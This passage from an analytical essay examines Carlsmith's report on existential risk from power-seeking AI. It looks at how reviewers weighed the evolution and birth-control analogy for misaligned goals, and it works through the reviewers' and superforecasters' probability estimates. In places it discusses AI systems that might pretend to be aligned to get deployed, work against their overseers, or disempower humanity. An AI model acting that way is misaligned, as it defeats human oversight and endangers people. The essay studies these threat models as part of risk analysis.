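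Carlsmith replied that something like this objection was part of his own thinking. He didn't see evolution as "especially strong evidence" about how hard inner alignment is when people are intelligently trying to achieve it. (Inner alignment means getting a trained system to have the goals its training criterion was supposed to produce.) He also gave some probability to the possibilities that AI systems will "just do what you train them to do" and that they won't kill people if nobody trains them to.

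Here Carlsmith judges the example's strength more directly than in the report's main passage on search. This judgment is compatible with what he told Garfinkel, because the human case can be evidence against the comforting thought without showing how hard a mismatch is to fix.

Much of the remaining disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares is about time. Carlsmith expects developers, helped by weaker AI tools, to spend years working with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. He also doubts that deployment will be a single irrevocable step, because developers can try systems in limited settings and withdraw them if something goes wrong. Human evolution doesn't help settle which of them is right.

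Evolution also comes up in their discussion of planning, which bears on premise 2. Soares argues that an AI system able to design working nanotechnology must in some sense be planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith asks whether a system could do it more the way a squirrel stores nuts. According to a summary of his reply, Soares agreed that such a system, if possible, would be the best known way to save the world, but he didn't expect it to be possible.

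One reader who commented on the published exchange wanted more discussion of inner alignment. The reader found many of the indirect arguments worrying, including "vague analogies" to evolution, but saw no decisive reason to think that powerful AI systems would strongly tend toward the wrong goals. Another reader denied that condom use is a failure, because planned children may do better and evolution favors long-term success. This reader also counted books and ideas as ways for people to reproduce themselves.

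Delaying children could increase how many descendants a person has in the long run, though the reader admitted needing a source for the claim that planned children fare better. Counting books as reproduction is less helpful, because Carlsmith's imagined designer wanted people to pass on their *genes*. If ideas count too, it is hard to think of any human ambition that would show a mismatch.

### Human morality as a hopeful sign

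Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, used evolution to argue against a different premise, and he didn't discuss the human example in his answer on alignment. He described himself as less steeped in the debate about AI and found the report's discussion of alignment generally persuasive. He accepted Carlsmith's probability for premise 3, though he thought most misaligned systems would be only subtly misaligned. He expected developers to solve the more basic problems, including problems with proxies, because AI systems wouldn't be useful otherwise.

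Aschenbrenner brings up evolution in discussing premise 6, the claim that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. He calls evolution "a very naive, dumb optimization algorithm" and points out that it still produced people with a sophisticated morality. He asks why AI training shouldn't do the same, and suggests that a smarter system would be more likely to know what is right. Because he can't distinguish the AI case from our own evolutionary situation, he would halve the probability that disempowerment leads to catastrophe.

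Carlsmith was unsympathetic. He didn't expect intelligent systems to converge on the right values just because they understand more, and he thought the right values for people to pursue depend closely on what people happen to care about. He also thought that if developers trained a system by gradient descent to maximize clicks on a website, the training process itself wouldn't give it anything like human morality. If Aschenbrenner was unsure whether such a system's values were any worse than his own, Carlsmith suspected a deeper disagreement that would lead Aschenbrenner to a general skepticism about morality.

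Carlsmith has the stronger argument here. Aschenbrenner judges evolution's result by the values evolution gave us, so his approval isn't surprising. The click-maximizing system would presumably approve of its own values too. The imagined designer wanted only the spread of genes, so she might regard a morality that leads people to raise other people's children or take vows of celibacy as another case of search producing something she didn't intend.

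Someone could still defend a weaker version of Aschenbrenner's argument. Human morality may have come partly from features of our ancestors' lives that AI training could share, such as repeated dealings with others who could reward cooperation or punish cheating. Carlsmith allows that intelligent agents may often cooperate because it serves their interests, but he doubts that this would protect those with little power as much as they would like. Defending this version would also require evidence about the conditions in which AI systems learn, beyond the fact that evolution and gradient descent are both simple optimization processes.

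Aschenbrenner's other main disagreement was about premise 5. He thought people and rival AI systems would restrain a dangerous system, much as countries and companies restrain one another now. Carlsmith replied that competition among humans hasn't given chimpanzees any power. Aschenbrenner's conclusion that AI catastrophe is unlikely therefore doesn't come from rejecting the birth control example.

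Garfinkel, who was skeptical of the evolution argument, singled out another of the report's chimpanzee comparisons for praise. He said the story of the genetically engineered chimpanzees had moved him a little toward Carlsmith's view of deployment. He could accept that story and still doubt the evolution argument.

### What the other reviewers contested

Carlsmith's summary lists no objection to the evolution argument from any other reviewer. It does record objections that affect nearby parts of his case.

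Wallace suspected that people will have to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system. He doubted that developers would instill goals through anything as crude as training data. The anonymous software engineer similarly thought that making AI systems more capable might require better control over how they make decisions. If they are right, developers of APS systems won't rely on search in the way Carlsmith describes, and the comparison with evolution won't apply to the systems that matter most.

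Human evolution is some evidence against a strong form of Wallace's view. Natural selection involves no understanding of goals, yet it produced planners who understand power, so producing such planners can't strictly require understanding goals. But it took an enormous amount of time and a whole planet of living things. Wallace could reasonably reply that people with limited time and computing power will need to know more about what they are building.

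Thorstad asked for more support for instrumental convergence, which he examined at length in his 2026 paper, and for a clearer account of planning and strategic awareness. He gave premise 3 by far the lowest probability of any reviewer. According to Carlsmith's summary, Levinstein wanted more attention to the fact that people aren't especially power-seeking. This also appeals to the human case, but it concerns how people act on their desires, not whether those desires match what evolution selected for.

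Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought alignment was more likely to be difficult than Carlsmith did. Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about getting useful warnings and about how well civilization would respond. Lifland thought the report encouraged readers to ask whether a particular AI system would cause a disaster, and he wanted them to ask instead how the world could reach a lasting state in which *nobody* deploys a system that disempowers humanity. That could be hard, because many different people may eventually be able to build such systems. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have emphasized this more, but he thought estimating the chance of a good outcome in general would bring in too many other questions.

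The other recorded objections have less to do with the evolution argument. Nanda wanted the report to say more about timelines and about how biases, as well as rational calculation, might affect decisions to deploy. Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding high-impact failures and suggested that humans might sometimes be wrong not to hand over power. The anonymous computer scientist thought the report neglected connections between catastrophes from misaligned AI and catastrophes from people misusing AI.

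### Why silence is weak evidence

Reviewers who didn't object to the human example didn't necessarily support it. Carlsmith's summary has a column for main objections but none for arguments a reviewer liked, so it wouldn't record agreement with the example. It probably wouldn't record a minor doubt either, since he describes each reviewer's position in a few short sentences.

The review form made reviewers unlikely to mention evolution, even in their full reviews. It had one question on whether the whole discussion of alignment was persuasive, and Open Philanthropy's introduction to that question summarized the problem with search in a single sentence that didn't mention evolution. The reviewers also had to assess AI timelines, incentives, deployment and the possible fate of humanity, so many of them probably had little reason to comment on a paragraph about evolution and birth control.

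Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of reviewers who accepted the evolution argument would say nothing about it, and that 80% of those who doubted it would also say nothing. For someone who began with no idea which group a reviewer belonged to, silence would raise the chance of acceptance only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

We could infer more from a reviewer's silence on evolution if the form had asked about it specifically, or if the reviewer had gone through the problem with search in detail, as Garfinkel did. Aschenbrenner's review is an intermediate case, because he read the alignment section, found it generally persuasive, and was thinking about evolution when he reached premise 6. He probably had no strong objection to the human example, but he may have thought it didn't matter much.

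A reviewer's probability for premise 3 isn't a reliable measure of how much the human example influenced them either. A reviewer could give a high probability because of problems with proxies, the difficulty of understanding neural networks or the possibility of deception. One who found the example convincing could still give a low probability, because the premise requires dangerous systems that look attractive to deploy. To learn how much the example mattered, Open Philanthropy would have had to ask reviewers what probability they would have given without it.

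## How much the evolution argument counts in the probability estimates

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of his six premises but none to the human example, and he doesn't say how his estimate would change without it. Readers can only infer the example's effect from the numbers he gives, and the result depends heavily on what they believe about the other five premises.

### Six credences and their product

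The numbers are credences (subjective probabilities), and Carlsmith asks readers to hold them "very lightly". The middle column below gives his credence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column gives the running product of these credences.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
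| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His 65% for premise 4 is fairly high because premises 2 and 3 already suppose that people can easily build dangerous systems and feel tempted to deploy them. He doesn't go higher partly because he expects smaller failures to give warning, and partly because everyone has strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humans losing control. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

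Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the six premises, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that such scenarios make up more than about half of the risk. He also quoted a footnote on how unstable his numbers are. The total ranges from about 0.1% with optimistic estimates for the premises to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

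In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises. He gives 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to catastrophe given both, which multiply to about 4.6%. His number for alignment difficulty is lower than the 40% in the main version because this version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. If the two versions agree, he must give alignment difficulty about 15% when incentives are weak, since his probability of strong incentives is 80% and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

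The shorter version's estimate should be at least as high as the longer one's, because it covers all the same scenarios and some others, but it is half a percentage point lower. The difference is presumably just rounding. Still, a consideration that changes the total by half a point has no more effect than this inconsistency between Carlsmith's own two versions.

### From birth control to 40%

Human evolution bears on Carlsmith's 40% estimate indirectly, as an illustration of the problem with search. He doesn't mention it when he explains the estimate. He repeats his view from section 4.5 that full PS-alignment will be especially hard if developers rely on search, though he adds that 50 years is a long time to make progress. He then says he expects problems with proxies and search to make objectives harder to control.

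Carlsmith uses human evolution as one of several examples of a single difficulty, and he discusses other difficulties too. He expects people to have trouble understanding advanced systems, and he allows that some systems may actively work against their overseers. But he thinks training against observable power-seeking may help a lot if developers keep enough control over deployed systems.

Much of Carlsmith's explanation concerns whether a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy, as premise 3 requires. The human example doesn't address this, because human desires aren't evidence about how a company weighs liability against profit. A system might look attractive by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but he considers this a fairly specific behavior that requires the system to care about being deployed and its overseers to miss the deception. He expects ordinary testing to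 reveal many other problems, and he expects regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make people hesitate. But decision-makers may overestimate their control over a very profitable system, or deploy one they distrust because their rivals will.

Evolution may also influence the 80% for premise 2, in both directions. The human case supports Carlsmith's suggestion that planning could emerge as a byproduct of training, while his warning against reasoning from how humans do things supports the 20% chance he gives that the premise is false. He doesn't give either consideration a separate number.

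### A worked example

Let c be the credence in premise 3. With the other five credences fixed, the total is

0.65 × 0.80 × c × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.128c.

Raising the probability of premise 3 by ten percentage points adds about 1.3 points to the total, so the total would be only 12.8% even if premise 3 were certain.

Now suppose that the human example multiplied Carlsmith's odds on premise 3 by some factor B. (The odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 40% means odds of 2 to 3.) Without the example, his credence would be

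c′ = 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60B).

Carlsmith doesn't say how much the human example raised his odds for premise 3, so any figure is only illustrative. If it doubled the odds, removing it would lower premise 3 from 40% to 25% and the total from 5.1% to about 3.2%. If it raised the odds by a quarter, removing it would lower premise 3 to about 35% and the total to about 4.5%. A quarter seems closer to Carlsmith's view, since he told Soares that he didn't see evolution as especially strong evidence. If a quarter is right, the example changes the total about as much as the choice between the longer and shorter versions of his report.

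Someone could defend a doubling with Laplace's rule, since its move from 1/2 to 2/3 after a single case doubles the odds. But those are the odds of *mismatch*, and premise 3 requires a good deal more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that premise 3 has a 55% chance of being true if search usually produces mismatched objectives and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Then the credence in premise 3 is

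- with the human example: 2/3 × 55% + 1/3 × 10% = 40%
- without it: 1/2 × 55% + 1/2 × 10% = 32.5%

The total falls to about 4.2%. Doubling the odds of mismatch raises the odds of premise 3 by only about 38%, because mismatch doesn't guarantee premise 3, and premise 3 can be true without mismatch.

### Why no single figure is reliable

These calculations keep premise 4 fixed, but someone who stopped trusting the human example might well lower it too. If search rarely gives systems hidden objectives, the remaining failures may be milder or easier to catch in tests. With premise 3 at 25%, lowering premise 4 from 65% to 55% would reduce the total from 3.2% to 2.7%.

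The adjustment could also go the other way, because the credence in premise 4 is conditional on premise 3. Someone who expects alignment to be easy might think premise 3 could be true only if something had gone badly wrong, and might expect severe failures in that case.

The human example also overlaps with other evidence, such as the CoinRun experiments. Suppose that each alone would double the odds on premise 3, but that together they still only double the odds because they support the same point. Removing either one would then leave Carlsmith's 40% estimate unchanged, but removing both would lower it to 25%. The effect attributed to the human example therefore depends on whether it is counted before or after CoinRun.

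Carlsmith also has no earlier estimate for premise 3, made without knowing that people use birth control, to compare with the 40%, because he presumably knew this long before he thought about AI risk. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. The example may have influenced him mainly by bringing a possibility to mind. If so, he could forget the example and still keep both the argument and the 40%.

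Carlsmith's method could distort the other credences as well. He warns that people may not fully assume the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones, and that they may avoid very high numbers, so that every extra premise lowers the product. If this has made his other five credences too low, 0.128 is also too low, and the human example counts for more than calculated. One commenter on the draft described such decompositions more favorably, as a common tool of good forecasters that is useful because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen.

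### The reviewers' numbers

The reviewers' credences show how much the answer varies. The third column below is the product of each reviewer's credences in all the premises except alignment difficulty, so it corresponds to Carlsmith's 0.128.

| Reviewer | Alignment difficulty | Other credences multiplied | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 0.81 | above 77% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 0.028 | 2% |
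| Kokotajlo | 75% | 0.58 | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 0.40 | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 0.128 | 9% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 0.18 | 12% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 0.070 | 3.5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.013 | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 40% | 0.128 | 5% |
| Wallace | 30% | 0.057 | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 0.027 | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | none given | not available | below 0.001% |

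These figures are not all strictly comparable. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares used the three-premise version and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, so his figure for alignment difficulty assumes only that APS systems are feasible. He thought the resulting 77% was a bit too low, and most of his hope came from the possibility of people having more time than he expects. Wallace gave no number for premise 6, so his product leaves it out. Reviewers could also state a total different from the product of their credences. Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. He shared Soares's worry that arguments with many stages push estimates down.

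Seven of the eleven reviewers who gave a number for alignment difficulty put it higher than Carlsmith's 40%, so he was relatively optimistic about the premise that the human example supports. But a high probability for that premise doesn't guarantee a high probability of catastrophe. The software engineer gave alignment difficulty 80% and catastrophe only 2%, largely because this reviewer expected warnings and feedback to prevent major failures and gave premise 4 just 10%.

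Nanda was less sure than Carlsmith about incentives and more pessimistic about disempowerment, but each man's credences other than the one on alignment multiply to 0.128. The difference between Nanda's overall 9% and Carlsmith's 5% therefore comes from alignment, where Nanda gave 70% and Carlsmith 40%.

If Garfinkel had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his total would have risen only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Most of the gap between his total and Carlsmith's comes from the other premises, especially Garfinkel's 30% for feasibility by 2070. His doubts about the evolution argument were also only one part of his case on alignment.

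Views on evolution match the credences in the two clearest cases. Garfinkel, who doubted the comparison, gave alignment difficulty 15%, while Soares, who used it as a warning, gave it 95%. But with only two people, the credences would fall in this order half the time even if they were unrelated to views on evolution. Garfinkel and Soares also disagree about many other things, and either could have judged the human example partly by how well it fitted what he already believed about AI.

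The remaining numbers show little pattern. Aschenbrenner treated evolution as a hopeful precedent for AI morality but gave alignment difficulty the same 40% as Carlsmith. Thorstad gave it 0.1%, far below Garfinkel, but Carlsmith's summary of Thorstad's objections doesn't mention evolution. Twelve reviewers are too few to show whether the human example affects people's estimates, especially since most expressed no opinion on it and they weren't a random sample.

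The table shows why people could agree about the strength of the human example and still disagree about its importance. Suppose the example doubled everyone's odds on premise 3. Without it, Kokotajlo's probability for that premise would fall from 75% to 60%, and the product of his credences would fall by almost nine percentage points. Carlsmith's product would fall by two points, and the software engineer's by about a third of a point.

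The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who wasn't one of the commissioned reviewers, also tried the exercise before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, then decided he had underestimated premise 4 and that 4% would be closer. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and considered it tiny compared with the uncertainty in both estimates.

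### The superforecasters

Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported the results of the separate survey of superforecasters. The superforecasters first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their views. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the median answers for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

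The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones. Their median probability for the whole argument was 1%. Multiplying their six median probabilities gives about 0.2%. The two figures differ because the median of many people's overall estimates need not equal the product of their medians for each premise.

They gave alignment difficulty a 58% probability, higher than Carlsmith's, but still thought catastrophe much less likely than he did. The 58% doesn't show how many of them found the human example convincing. Their other medians multiply to 0.0036, so the example could have little effect on the product. If it had doubled their odds on alignment difficulty, removing it would lower that estimate from 58% to 41% and the product from 0.21% to 0.15%.

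The superforecasters sounded more worried when asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of APS systems. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if someone develops AGI by 2070. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two kinds of system are defined differently, but he isn't sure that this justifies such a large gap.

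Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the forecasters' numbers. He hadn't found their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to defer to forecasters on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He was also less inclined to defer on premise 6 because he regarded it as largely a question of ethics. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimates at least a little, since higher forecasts from them would have made him more worried.

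### The increase to above 10%

Carlsmith's May 2022 note gives the new total of more than 10% without explaining it. He had already used the higher figure at Harvard that March. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he explained the change without mentioning evolution. He said he had become more worried, "especially for premises two through five", though he hadn't settled on new numbers for them. He also suspected that dividing the argument into so many premises had made the original total too low.

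The total could have doubled without a large change in Carlsmith's credence in any one premise. For example, multiplying his credences in premises 2 to 5 by 1.18 would have raised them to about 94%, 47%, 77% and 47%, and the total to 10%. If only his credence in alignment difficulty had changed, it would have had to rise to 78% to produce the same total. So the revision doesn't show that he had come to find the human example more convincing.

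The higher estimate was no more stable. When an audience member asked how confident he was, Carlsmith said that, depending on his mood, his estimate could be 40% or higher, or quite low. He was disturbed by how much the reviewers disagreed, and was taking this into account only "hazily".

Carlsmith gave no new total when he published the superforecasters' results in October 2023. Two years later, he left Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was "substantially more worried about classic existential risk from misalignment" than the median person there seemed to be. Without a figure for that median, his comparison can't be turned into a probability.
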